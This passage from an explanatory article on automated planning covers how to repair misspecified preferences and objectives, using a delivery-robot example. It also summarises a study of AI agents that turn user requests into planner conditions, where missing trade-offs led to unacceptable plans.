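| The objective is right, but the search needs guidance | keep the function as a guide | a separate objective for finished plans |
| The score is the objective, and other weights would satisfy the user's statements | refit the weights | enough statements to narrow down the weights |
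| The utility function is right, but there are too many plans to compare | discard plans by their bounds | a utility function that can be bounded part by part |
| No weights satisfy the statements, or the user cares how the plan unfolds | write the preferences into the problem | a value for each goal, combination or condition that matters |

For the delivery robot, refitting the weights to 30 and 5 is enough. If its planner accepts only compulsory goals and action costs, the designer can use the same numbers in Keyder and Geffner's construction. Bounds would save almost no work because there are only four plans to compare.

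### When the proxy has only moved

Each of these repairs can repeat the original mistake elsewhere. Suppose the designer rewrites the delivery problem but takes the goal values from E, so that skipping either delivery adds 10 to a plan's total. The totals for plans A, B, C and D are then 14, 11, 12 and 20. An optimal planner returns plan B and can prove that no plan has a lower total, but the user is no better off than before.

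This risk is common because, as the survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) notes, most systems use PDDL3, in which preferences ultimately become a numerical value. One warning sign is that nobody can say which of the user's answers a reward came from, or what one point is worth in fuel. Another is that the choice of plan depends on an unchecked number. In the rewritten delivery problem, plan C ranks above plan A once the mail is worth more than 8 units of fuel, so a designer who guessed 5 should ask the user about the mail before trusting the result.

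The written request can also be a proxy for what the user wants. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that turn a user's request into conditions for a planner. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but accept 3.3 if the meals are much cheaper. A planner that treats 3.8 as a strict minimum will never offer the cheaper restaurant. On travel tasks, adding one such trade-off to the conditions raised the share of acceptable plans from 12 to 55 percent with one planner, and from 14 to 47 percent with another. Without any conditions, the shares were only 8 and 11 percent, because the planners had too many unacceptable plans to choose from.

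Zhang and colleagues selected tasks in which a worthwhile trade-off was missing from the request, so these figures don't measure how often real requests have this fault. The users were also simulated, although 20 human participants agreed with the simulated user in 76 percent of their individual choices. Designers can still look for the fault by showing users complete plans. In the study, agents that did this recovered the missing preferences better than agents that asked questions, with the same model and feedback limit.

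After any repair, the designer should therefore show the user a few finished plans, including some that the new conditions exclude or the new score ranks low. For the delivery robot, the designer could show plans A and C side by side with their fuel figures. If the user picks the plan that the repaired planner would reject, the designer should correct the goal values before working on the search again. The designer should also repeat the ordinal and search-effort tests, using comparisons that were not used in the repair.
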